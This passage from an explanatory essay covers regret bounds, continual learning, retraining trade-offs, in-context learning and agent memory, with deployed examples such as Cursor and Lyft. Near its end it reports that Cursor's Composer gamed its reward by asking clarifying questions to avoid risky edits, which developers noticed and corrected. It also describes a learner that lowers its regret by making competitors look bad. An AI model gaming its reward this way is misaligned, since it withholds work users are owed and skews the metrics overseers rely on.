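In the first parcel example, the old error is 0.05. The robot's rule and the correct rule disagree about film-wrapped parcels, which rose from 5% to 40% of the total, so the rules' rate of disagreement rose by 0.35. No other pair of rules has a larger change, provided that the mix within each kind of parcel stayed the same. The correct rule works before and after, so λ is zero. The bound is 0.05 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.40, which equals the error that occurred. A simpler bound in the same paper counts every difference between the two distributions, even those that no rule is sensitive to, and gives them double weight. For the parcels it is 0.75.

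A developer can estimate the shift term without any correct answers, by mixing old and new inputs and training a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the further the inputs have moved. But the bound must also include an allowance for chance differences between the two samples. With the robot's million rules, 99% confidence and 10,000 inputs from each period, this allowance can be as much as 0.80, which makes the bound nearly worthless. With a million inputs from each period, it falls to about 0.10. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for certifying a particular system.

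A change in what people want is harder to detect, because it shows up in λ. In the earlier example, a reader became a customer of a shop and started wanting its newsletters. If they are 10% of her mail and the filter used to be right about everything, its error has risen from 0 to 10%. The mix of messages has not changed, so d is zero, and a classifier trained to tell last month's mail from this month's would do no better than chance. But every possible rule is wrong about the newsletters in one month or the other, so λ is 0.10. Detecting the change requires asking her or watching what she takes out of the junk folder.

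Once a few such corrections are available, the developer has to decide how much weight to give them. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise

α × error on new data + (1 − α) × error on old data

Raising α reduces the penalty for the shift but makes the result depend more on a small sample. The best α depends on how far apart the two sets of data are and how many examples each contains. In tests on classifying opinions in text, intermediate weights worked better than using only old data, using only new data or counting every example equally.

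### Regret

Gold's and Valiant's definitions both treat learning as finding a solution. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with endless adaptation. Online learning theory lets the data change at any time and for any reason. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) points out that without a probability model of the data, there is no expected error to bound. It instead adds up the learner's actual losses and compares the total with what the learner could have achieved.

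Suppose the parcel robot has ten rules for judging fragility. For each parcel, every rule gives a number between 0 (sturdy) and 1 (fragile), the robot combines them into its own number, and a person then reveals the truth. The loss is the gap between the number and the truth, so it is always between 0 and 1. After T rounds (T here is a number of rounds, not a class of tasks),

regret = the robot's total loss − the total loss of the best single rule

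The best rule is the one that turns out to have the smallest total, so nobody can know at the start which it will be. The robot can still do nearly as well by taking a weighted average. Each rule has the weight e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a positive constant that controls how quickly the robot abandons a losing rule. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* contains a proof that, for every possible sequence of outcomes,

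regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8

where N is the number of rules. This requires a loss function that is convex, so that averaging predictions never costs more than averaging their losses. The first term is the cost of being slow to find the best rule, and the second is the cost of overreacting to recent results. Minsky saw the same conflict between fast and slow learning, and here there is an exact compromise. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the terms equal, and the bound becomes

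regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For ten rules and 10,000 parcels, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or 0.011 per parcel. After those 10,000 parcels, a rule whose total loss is 100 higher than the best rule's has little more than 1% of the best rule's weight.

The developer needs to know T in advance to choose η this way, but few systems are released with a known end date. Restarting the learner in periods that double in length solves this, but raises the bound from 107 to about 366. Reducing η gradually is better and gives 215. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) uses a slightly different schedule to lower the bound to √(T ln N), or about 152. So not knowing the end date weakens the worst-case guarantee only a little.

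The choice of loss matters more. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994) show in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* that an algorithm by Vladimir Vovk has a total regret of at most ½ ln N if the loss is the square of the gap. With ten rules that is 1.15, however long the robot runs. If the loss is the gap itself, no algorithm has a regret bound that holds for every number of rounds.

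All these guarantees are relative to the available rules. If the best of the ten rules is wrong about 40% of parcels, it loses 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, and the robot may lose up to 4,107. The robot could therefore be wrong about 41% of the time and still have low regret. Haussler and his coauthors allow their algorithm to "make a large loss if none of the experts is good". Performance can even get worse while the guarantee improves, because the bound on average regret halves whenever the run becomes four times as long, whether or not the parcels are getting harder for every rule. A company's report of low regret therefore tells customers very little unless it also includes the best rule's error.

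### A best choice that moves

Ordinary regret also has a weakness when the environment changes, even though it is meant to handle change. Suppose the robot has two rules. Rule A is always right for the first 5,000 parcels and always wrong for the next 5,000, and rule B is the reverse. Each rule makes 5,000 mistakes. A robot that also makes 5,000 mistakes has zero regret, although switching from A to B after the first 5,000 parcels would have avoided every mistake.

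Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may change over time. In this example it is 5,000. No learner can keep it low if the best choice changes unpredictably at every step, so useful bounds depend on how much change there is. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) compares the learner with the best sequence that switches at most C times. The bound grows with √(C + 1) if the learner is given C in advance, and with C + 1 if it is not. Going from no switches to three therefore doubles the bound in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Someone running a deployed system can estimate C from past data, but C describes the future environment, and one new competitor or supplier may make the estimate wrong.

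### A world that reacts

Both kinds of regret compare the learner's loss with the loss another choice would have produced in the same situations, assuming that the choice would not have changed those situations. That assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts, because the forecast does not affect the weather. It is less reasonable for a robot working among people, or for any system that retrains on data it has influenced.

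A hypothetical hospital robot can deliver supplies through a corridor or a ward. Its first delivery arrives on time either way. But if it goes through the ward, it frightens the patients, and the staff refuse to use it again. Every later delivery fails, whichever route the robot picks. Its ordinary regret is zero, since the other route would also have failed for each later delivery. If it had always used the corridor, all 10,000 deliveries would have succeeded.

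Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to capture this. Write f_t for the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far, and x₁, x₂ and so on for its actions. The two measures compare the learner's total loss with different totals for an alternative action y:

ordinary regret: the sum of f_t(x₁, …, x_(t−1), y)

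policy regret: the sum of f_t(y, …, y, y)

In the first sum, y is evaluated against the world's reactions to what the learner actually did. In the second, the learner plays y from the start and the world reacts to that. If the hospital robot picks its first route by tossing a coin, its expected policy regret is about 5,000 failed deliveries. The two measures are equal when the world does not react to the learner's choices.

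Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could even get low ordinary regret by finding and repeating an action that makes every option bad in the next round. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". A later paper, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), also finds no natural interpretation for ordinary regret when the opponent adapts.

Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues use a case like the hospital's to prove that, for any learner, there is some reactive world in which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is because the learner has to make its first choice before it knows anything.

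A guarantee is still possible when losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions. The learner can hold each action for a batch of more than m rounds, then learn from the average loss over the batch. Most of that average reflects the action's losses after earlier actions have stopped affecting them. This method can adapt any standard algorithm with a good bound on ordinary regret, even if m isn't known exactly.

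Batching slows learning. Suppose a learner has ten possible actions and sees only the loss of the one it takes, and each loss depends on that action and the one before it. With the standard algorithm that Arora and colleagues use as their example, the bound on policy regret is about 0.5 per round after 10,000 rounds, which is close to no guarantee, and about 0.11 after a million. Repeating a bad action for a whole batch may also be unacceptable in a hospital, whatever the effect on average loss. And if the staff never take the robot back, batching doesn't help, because the effect of its first trip never wears off.

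## Learning that never stops

Regret measures how well a learner performed, whether or not it is still changing. In 2023, Abel and colleagues asked instead which problems reward a learner for continuing to change. They call a reinforcement learning problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning", and much of their paper is about what it means for an agent to stop learning.

### Agents, bases and learning rules

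An agent takes actions and receives observations, and its history is the full record of both. Formally, the agent is a function that gives the probability of each action after any possible history. This function describes how the agent learns as well as how it behaves. The three-weight mail filter and its rule for correcting the weights together form one agent, which uses all the mail and corrections so far to decide what to do with the next message.

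To separate learning from behaviour, Abel and colleagues choose a set of simpler agents, which they call a basis. For the mail filter, the obvious basis is every filter with three fixed weights. A learning rule then selects a member of the basis to act after each history:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here h is the history, σ(h) is the member that the learning rule selects, and λ(h) is what the whole agent does. An agent settles if, after some possible history, it behaves exactly like one member of the basis from then on, whatever happens next. A continual learner is an agent that never settles. The mail filter is a continual learner if c stays at 0.1, because a long enough run of corrections could always change its decisions. If its developer sets c to zero after a year, it settles on the weights it has that day. A problem calls for continual learning if all the best available agents, by the chosen measure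 of performance, are continual learners.

Only that last step involves performance. A corridor light that goes on and off every minute is a continual learner relative to the basis "always on" and "always off", though nobody would say it learns. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as switching among the members of some basis that doesn't contain it. They number the possible histories and build two agents. One copies the original agent after even-numbered histories and does something else after odd-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse. Switching between them reproduces the original. Since every agent can count as searching in this sense, the useful questions are whether the search ever ends and whether ending it reduces performance.

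### Ten hidden environments

Abel and colleagues tested the idea with ten environments that share the same positions and actions but differ in where the walls and rewards are. The environment has a 0.001 chance of switching at each step, so each one lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees its position but not which environment it is in, and a policy that is best in one environment is no longer best after a switch.

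Both agents in the experiment use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each position and shifts that estimate toward new evidence. The step size determines how far the estimate shifts, as c does in the mail filter. One agent has a constant step size of 0.1, while the other's shrinks to zero over time, so that it eventually can't revise its estimates at all. Both usually take the action with the highest estimate, but explore at random with probability 0.15. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward. Its old estimates keep only about a tenth of their original influence after 22 further updates, so what it learned in the previous environment soon fades.

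The authors call this conclusion "unsurprising", and the set-up makes it very likely. The experiment shows that one agent that keeps learning outperforms one that stops for good. It doesn't include an agent that freezes its policy and resumes learning when its reward drops, which is closer to what operators do when they retrain a system.

### Two awkward results

Suppose a robot has learned a good policy for each of the ten environments and can tell within a few steps which one it is in. Relative to a basis of single-environment policies, it never settles, because it keeps switching between them. But if the basis also includes the policy "identify the environment, then act accordingly", the same robot has already settled on it. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in one special case, adding the best agents to the basis turns a continual learning problem into an ordinary one, even though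 the environment and the agents' behaviour stay the same. Whether a language model with frozen weights and a growing file of notes is a continual learner also depends on the basis.

Abel and colleagues give two reasons why this does not make the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence has to rely on some arbitrary point of reference. They also point out that engineering constraints narrow the choice of basis in practice. A neural network's design determines the basis, which is every possible setting of its weights, and the available memory limits how many weights there can be. This answer is reasonable for a developer describing its own system, but less useful to a customer comparing two products, because each developer could choose a basis relative to which its product has settled.

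*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds conditions that an outsider could check more easily. It describes a target agent that learns during uninterrupted use, is not told where one task ends and the next begins, and has no resets that erase the consequences of its actions. The agent must also work within declared limits on storage, model size and computation.

The other awkward result is that no general procedure can determine whether an agent ever settles. For example, an environment could run a computer program one step at a time and show its current state to an agent that answers "not yet" until the program halts and "halted" from then on. With a basis whose only member always answers "halted", this agent settles if and only if the program halts. A general test for settling would therefore also be a general test for halting, which Alan Turing proved impossible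 in the 1930s.

This matters less in practice than it may seem. A developer can show that a particular filter has settled by pointing out that c is zero. The proof also doesn't apply to questions about a fixed period, since anyone can run a program for a million steps and see whether it has halted by then. Behdin and colleagues mention a looser version of settling, in which an agent only has to stay close to one policy. They consider it relevant to real systems because these have a range of acceptable performance.

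### When the world is too big to learn

Continual learning can help even in an environment that never changes. The Big World Hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), summarizing an earlier talk by Javed, explains that such an agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that algorithms that learn continually and use little computation are a promising approach.

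Take a cleaning robot that can store only one number, for how hard its wheels should grip. The right setting is 0.2 on tile and 0.8 on carpet, and the robot spends 1,000 steps on one floor before moving to the other. A fixed setting of 0.5 is wrong by 0.3 at every step, and no other fixed setting has a smaller average error. Suppose the robot instead gets feedback and moves its setting a tenth of the way toward the right value at each step. Its error is 0.6 when the floor changes and then shrinks by a tenth each step, so

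total error over 1,000 steps ≈ 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

or 0.006 per step. The building is the same throughout. The robot benefits from continuing to learn because it can't store both settings. With room for a second number and a sensor to recognise carpet, it could stop learning.

If so, larger models might eventually make continual learning unnecessary. Javed and Sutton argue that they won't, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts their argument with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. The hypothesis is roughly that different models converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator should work in the real world without further training. The need for continual learning probably differs between tasks,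 since lifting boxes in one warehouse is a much smaller problem than trading against other learning programs.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the argument independent of the agent's size. They treat the agent as part of its environment, much as a pattern of cells can act as a small computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Because the environment contains the agent, it is larger however much the agent grows. In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

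That conclusion depends largely on what the agent is trying to maximise. Lewandowski and colleagues use interactivity, which in their experiments measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning therefore gains nothing by this measure. The owner of a mail filter wants mail sorted correctly, and the result doesn't show that freezing the filter would make it worse at that. The experiments also suggest a practical problem, since deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are simpler, did better as their capacity grew.

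### The argument for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to real products in their position paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A problem calls for continual learning if its best agents never stop learning.
2. Most deployed agents lack the capacity, time or data to reach a policy that is optimal in every situation they will meet.
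3. Many of them still receive a reward signal after release, such as clicks, completed rides or accepted suggestions.
4. By continuing to adapt to that signal, an agent can do better than by settling on any policy within its reach.
5. The best agents in such deployments therefore never stop learning, and developers should use continual learning methods.

The authors call a deployment "measurable" if it has both the limits in premise 2 and the reward signal in premise 3. They accept that other deployments may not need continual learning. One checkers engine, for example, has provably solved the game, so it has nothing left to learn. They also exclude systems without a reliable reward. A robot vacuum cleaner may have many instruments to score it in a factory but receive only sporadic feedback in a home, and a faulty sensor could cause it to learn the wrong behavior.

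The argument is weakest where it moves from what the best agents do to which methods developers should use. Behdin and colleagues themselves distinguish continual learning problems from the algorithms meant to solve them. Nobody may know how to build the best agent for a problem, and existing algorithms may forget old skills or overreact to noise. A frozen policy could then do better than any available continual learner, even if it is worse than the ideal one.

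Their own experiment, the Rusting Pendulum, is evidence for premise 4 in a simple case. An agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while rust increases the friction in its hinge. One version learns throughout a run of 250,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers copy its policy every 30,000 steps and run each copy without updates. Without rust, the frozen policies eventually match the learner. With rust, they fall behind because they have not learned to push hard enough. The same pattern appears across 30 runs. However, the reward is always available and a failed attempt harms nobody. Copying the policy more often would presumably narrow the gap.

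Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after release: changes in the environment, changes in people's goals, the effects of the system's own actions, and situations that training never covered. Some of these situations are "black swans", rare and very harmful events that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible.

Learning from reward is best suited to gradual changes in the environment, such as a rusting hinge. When the goal changes, somebody has to change the reward, and until then learning takes the system further toward the old goal. Behdin and colleagues suggest that continual learners may be able to adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch, but this depends on someone expressing those rules in the reward. A system can learn from the first black swan only after it has happened. When a system alters its own environment, rewards that rise from one day to the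 next may hide damage done earlier, as in the hospital robot example for policy regret.

### Cursor Tab and Lyft

The paper's main commercial examples are a code editor and a ride service. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They explain the reward with a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

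expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions and collecting responses to them. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changes, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, the new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 253 of them. They would reject about 537, down from 750, so the main benefit is fewer interruptions. Jackson and colleagues compare the new model with the previous one, so the result doesn't show how much of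 the gain came from updating every two hours and how much from training on users' responses at all.

Lyft uses learning to decide which driver should pick up which passenger. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system that estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. In their example, a driver in Oakland at 7 am can expect $225. When a driver completes a trip, the system corrects its estimate. Leaving out a discount for time, the rule is

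new value = old value + α × (fare + value at destination − old value)

Suppose α is 0.1 and the driver takes a $45 fare to a place where drivers can expect $200. The target is $245, so the estimate for Oakland rises by $2 to $227. The target is partly an estimate, as in Samuel's checkers program.

Testing the system was difficult because both versions would have drawn on the same drivers. If Lyft had used the new system for half its passengers, better-placed drivers would also have helped the other half. Instead, Lyft switched the system on and off across all its markets for a month. Most measures took two to three hours to stabilise after it came on, so each period had to last more than four hours. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, cancellations by passengers fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated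 the extra revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

These are strong results, but Lyft compared the new method with its older matching method. Other ride services had already used reinforcement learning to look ahead in this way, with estimates that stayed fixed for perhaps a week at a time. Lyft's experiment doesn't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of updating live. Live updates probably help at unusual times. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later. A weekly update would have been too late, though a frozen model that took current supply and demand as inputs might have captured some of the change.

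Lyft also restricted what could change. The system updates its estimates of driver value, while a conventional optimisation program still makes the matches. Azagirre and colleagues decided against deep learning for the estimates because it was not transparent enough for such a critical component. Even so, Sébastien Martin, one of the developers, said in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023) that with reinforcement learning "you give away a lot of control". For example, if the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching system is changing, it is hard to tell what caused the result.

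### Testing a system that changes

One objection to systems that keep learning after deployment is safety, since developers can test a frozen policy at length before anyone depends on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safer, because as conditions change it either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. The decline of the phishing detector trained on 2016 data supports their argument.

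But this is only an argument against freezing a system forever. Retraining with a check before each release also keeps a system up to date. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but they object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, which limits the system to what people know. This could matter for a robot exploring another planet, but in many products the operator wants a human to decide whether to release an update. Cursor Tab itself is a series of fixed versions that replace one another every couple of hours.

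The timing of updates is partly a question of cost. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calls the gap between a frozen model and one that has taken in all the evidence so far "learning debt", and recommends retraining when the expected cost of waiting justifies it. Suppose a parcel robot makes one more mistake per day for each day since its last update. If it gets an update every n days and each update has an expected cost of C mistakes, then

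average daily cost = n/2 + C/n

which is lowest when n = √(2C). Say that 1 update in 100 is bad, and that a check catches 90% of bad updates but costs as much as 50 mistakes.

| Harm from a bad update | Check before release? | Best interval between updates | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mistakes | No | 1.4 days | 1.4 mistakes |
| 100 mistakes | Yes | 10 days | 10 mistakes |
| 20,000 mistakes | No | 20 days | 20 mistakes |
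| 20,000 mistakes | Yes | 11.8 days | 11.8 mistakes |

With these figures, the check is worthwhile only if a bad update would cause more than about 5,600 mistakes. When bad updates do a lot of harm, the check also makes it worthwhile to update more often, because each update is less risky. The calculation assumes that small, frequent updates are as likely to go wrong and as harmful as large ones, which may make continual learning look worse than it is. Still, it suggests that unchecked learning is much easier to justify for code suggestions than for a surgical robot.

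Behdin and colleagues would like the agent to choose when to update. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It finds that the entire ranking of retraining policies changes depending on whether the model also learns from every new example. When there is a long delay before a new model is ready, periodic retraining is more robust than retraining in response to a trigger. Katz prefers triggers based on evidence to calendar schedules, but an operator with a slow release process would have to allow for the delay.

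A system that changes constantly also needs different tests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* recommends monitoring such learning continuously and testing earlier abilities whenever the task or the data changes. Those tests are hard to schedule if nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins, as in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Lyft's experiment is a better model for such cases because it tested the learning procedure in operation. That test is a more convincing answer to the safety objection than the fact that frozen policies decay, although the evidence is strongest for conditions like those of the test month.

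A system can also learn quickly and still be checked before each release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a newer system that updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code, as often as every five hours. The developers train the model on users' responses, test the new version and release it only if they find no significant decline. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But at one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

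## Which released systems are learning

Cursor may release a new version of Composer every five hours, but each version's weights stay fixed while programmers use it. Composer therefore learns after release only if "Composer" means the series of versions rather than any single one. Many disagreements about whether a product learns arise because people who agree about what it does have different ideas of what counts as the product.

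### Reacting and learning

Any useful program reacts to its input. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, and a chatbot gives different answers to different questions, but neither has to change in order to do this. A system learns after release only if its earlier uses change how it handles later ones, and change it for the better. It helps to ask:

1. Where is the system's boundary? The word "system" may mean the weights alone, the weights and any stored notes, or all of that plus the people who retrain it.
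2. What persists from one use to the next?
3. Does performance improve because of what persists?

Answering the last question means testing the system and a copy that lacks what the system has kept on the same tasks, then comparing the results, as with the retrained phishing detector.

| System | Boundary | What persists | Does performance improve because of it? | Is it learning after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
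| Frozen classifier in a changing world | The model | Nothing new | No | No |
| Cache | The program and its stored answers | Stored answers | In speed only | Only if speed is the measure |
| Model its maker retrains monthly | One version, or the product and its maker | New weights in each version | Usually, if the maker tests each version | The product is, but no single version is |
| Model updated from live feedback | The model and its update procedure | Changed weights or estimates | Depends on the feedback | Yes, if there is a gain |
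| Language model with examples in its prompt | The model and the conversation | Nothing after the conversation | Often, during the conversation | During the conversation only |
| Agent with saved notes or skills | The model and its files | Notes and skills | Depends on the notes | Yes, if there is a gain |
| Model that changes its own weights in use | The model | Changed weights, unless someone resets them | Often on new material, sometimes at the cost of old | Yes, if the changes last and help |

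The frozen mail filter caught less junk after the spammers changed their methods. If they had stopped sending spam instead, the filter's results would have improved, but it still would not have learned anything.

A cache qualifies as learning under Mitchell's definition, as Riddle pointed out, because it answers faster with use. Its answers don't get any better, though, and they can get worse. For example, a cache of shop prices can return yesterday's price after the shop has changed it.

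For a model that its maker retrains every month, the right boundary of the system depends on why someone is asking. A hospital checking whether it is running the version it tested should look at one version. An investor predicting how good the product will be next year should include the maker, its data and its staff.

Lyft's matching system is a clearer case of a released system that is learning, because it updates itself after each trip without needing anyone to approve a new version. Cursor Tab is a borderline case because each version is fixed but soon replaced.

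### Examples in a prompt

A language model can often do a new task after reading a few examples of it. A user might paste in twenty messages, each marked as junk or wanted, followed by one unmarked message, and the model predicts the missing mark. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term broadly, for a model's ability to adapt to and learn from whatever context it receives. The weights don't change, and the model is the same after the conversation as it was before. People disagree about whether it learned anything in the meantime.

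*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning formally counts as learning. It adapts Valiant's definition by treating the model and its prompt as the learner and the examples as its training data. The definition doesn't specify where a learner has to store what it has learned, so a model with fixed weights can still meet it.

To test how well this works, de Wynter gave four models nine tasks that used mostly arbitrary symbols, so that they had to rely on the examples rather than their knowledge of language. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros. Others were to find the sequence "abcabb" in a longer string or check whether a list of moves led out of a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 examples. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task could expect to score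 at most 95%.

With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at finding the sequence, 63% at checking routes through a maze and 16% at working out the balance left in a vending machine. The gap between the first two is surprising because they are the same formal type of task. The best results usually needed 50 or 100 examples, though people often think a handful is enough. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models started badly but nearly caught up as the number of examples grew, so their accuracy evidently depended mostly on the examples.

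Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, most steeply with prompts that had the model write out its reasoning step by step. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt without fully working out the rule behind them, and that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning.

The evidence for "weak" is less clear than it looks. Valiant's guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, but de Wynter's version of the definition requires a learner to do well on inputs from any source. The parcel robot that met a new kind of packaging would also fail this stricter test. Conventional methods in de Wynter's comparison, such as decision trees, failed it too, getting worse on unfamiliar inputs in every task but one. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompt examples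 with fine-tuning (training the weights further). Fine-tuning did better on familiar kinds of input, but the two did equally well on unfamiliar ones. Poor performance on unfamiliar inputs therefore seems to be a problem for learning in general.

The models De Wynter tested also date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still have trouble with complex tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

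Another doubt is whether the examples in a prompt teach the model a task or only show it which of its existing abilities to use. Someone who already speaks Portuguese and switches to it after hearing three words has not learned the language from those words. Similarly, if a model already knew 1,000 tasks and each example ruled out half of those still possible, ten examples would identify the right one. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that models whose training data is a mixture of hidden tasks can pick up these tasks efficiently from a prompt, and concludes that this is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

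Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt, and that their predictions almost always depend on the labels in the examples. But the models struggled to fully overcome preferences from their training, and they did not give equal weight to everything in the prompt.

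*From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a test that can reveal how a model used its examples, which a correct answer alone doesn't show. Suppose a prompt adds two made-up endings to invented words, first "-mo" for many or "-ta" for one, then "-ri" for near or "-su" for far. It shows every combination except "many and far", then asks for that form of a new word, "zup". A model that combines the two rules answers "zupmosu", while one that copies the ending from the "many and near" example answers "zupmori". The endings change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have memorised them in training.

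Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a mathematical case that prompt examples work like training. Most language models are transformers, in which a part called attention combines each word with the words before it. The next part multiplies the result by a table of weights, W. Write a for the output of attention without the examples and a′ for its output with them. The model computes Wa′, but it would get the same result without the examples if W changed by

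ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. With single numbers instead of tables, suppose W is 2, a is 3 and a′ is 4.5. The model computes 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives a change of 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, which would raise W to 3, and 3 × 3 is also 9. For a simplified transformer with suitable weights, Dherin and colleagues prove that the change is one step of ordinary training on the examples. It is the mail filter's correction rule, added up over all of them.

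They say that no computer ever carries out this change, and that it is only equivalent to what the model does. The change differs from one question to the next. If another question has an a of 1 and an a′ of 1.2, W would have to be 2.4 instead of 3, so no single set of new weights reproduces the prompt's effect on every question. The formula also holds for any prompt and any weights, even for a nonsense prompt given to an untrained model. It explains how a prompt can have the effect of a weight change, but only a performance test can show whether the effect is an improvement.

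*CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn new information from the material supplied with them. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved only 23.7% of them.

Under Mitchell's definition, a model that gets better at a new task over the course of a prompt has learned it, for as long as the prompt lasts. Kocabas requires the change to be more or less irreversible, which would exclude this. Under either definition, the end of the conversation is a less definite limit than it used to be, because an agent may work in one session for hours or days. A user may find that the model has picked up the house style since the morning, even though its maker can truthfully say that it doesn't learn from its users.

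### Agents with notes

An agent is a language model with software, called a harness, that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The harness can also save notes, past cases and procedures (often called skills) and add them to later prompts. For example, an agent might fail to file an expense report because the accounting program needs dates in a different format. If it saves a note about the format, it can get the dates right on the first try next month, even though its weights haven't changed.

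The system has learned from one mistake if it includes the notes, but not if it is just the weights. Sandewall counted stored data as part of the program, and Samuel's checkers program had a store of positions that improved its openings, so it seems odd to leave the notes out. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the opposing view in its title. Notes do have limits that weight changes don't, because they help only if the harness finds them at the right moment and the model applies them properly. Those limits are a reason to test whether the notes work, but a poor reason to exclude them in advance.

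Published by a team based mainly at University College London, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both possibilities with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system keeps outside them, e is the experience available at step n, and U is the update procedure. The paper then defines continual learning separately for neural networks and for agents. A neural network learns continually by adapting its weights to a sequence of tasks or to changing data. The goal is to add new knowledge without losing too much of the old, and stored examples may help. An agent learns continually by using its interactions and feedback to update its harness's saved state, its weights or both. The goal is to do better on later tasks while keeping useful abilities. An agent with fixed weights can therefore meet the definition for agents but not the one for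 networks.

Both definitions mention an aim but not a result. An agent whose notes make it perform worse would still be learning continually by the paper's definition, though it would not be learning at all by Mitchell's.

The exam has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, written by more than 50 experts. In one task, a team builds chips around an old version of a processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes matter to the team. It then uses its earlier findings as it diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the security fixes and writes a notice for customers. To pass a level, it has to meet every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items, and it can't try the next level until it passes.

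The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The weights were fixed, but each agent could keep its notes and skills between tasks. In the first run, agents could submit their work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could try once more. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second, when it finished 28 of the 120 tasks. The median gain from the extra attempt was 5.3 percentage points.

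Those gains don't measure lasting learning, because an agent that forgot everything between levels could also benefit from being told what was wrong and trying again. The paper acknowledges that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require a matched run in which the harness was reset before each task. For example, if an agent passed 48% of levels with its notes and 47% without them, then however much it had written, the notes would have raised its pass rate by only one percentage point.

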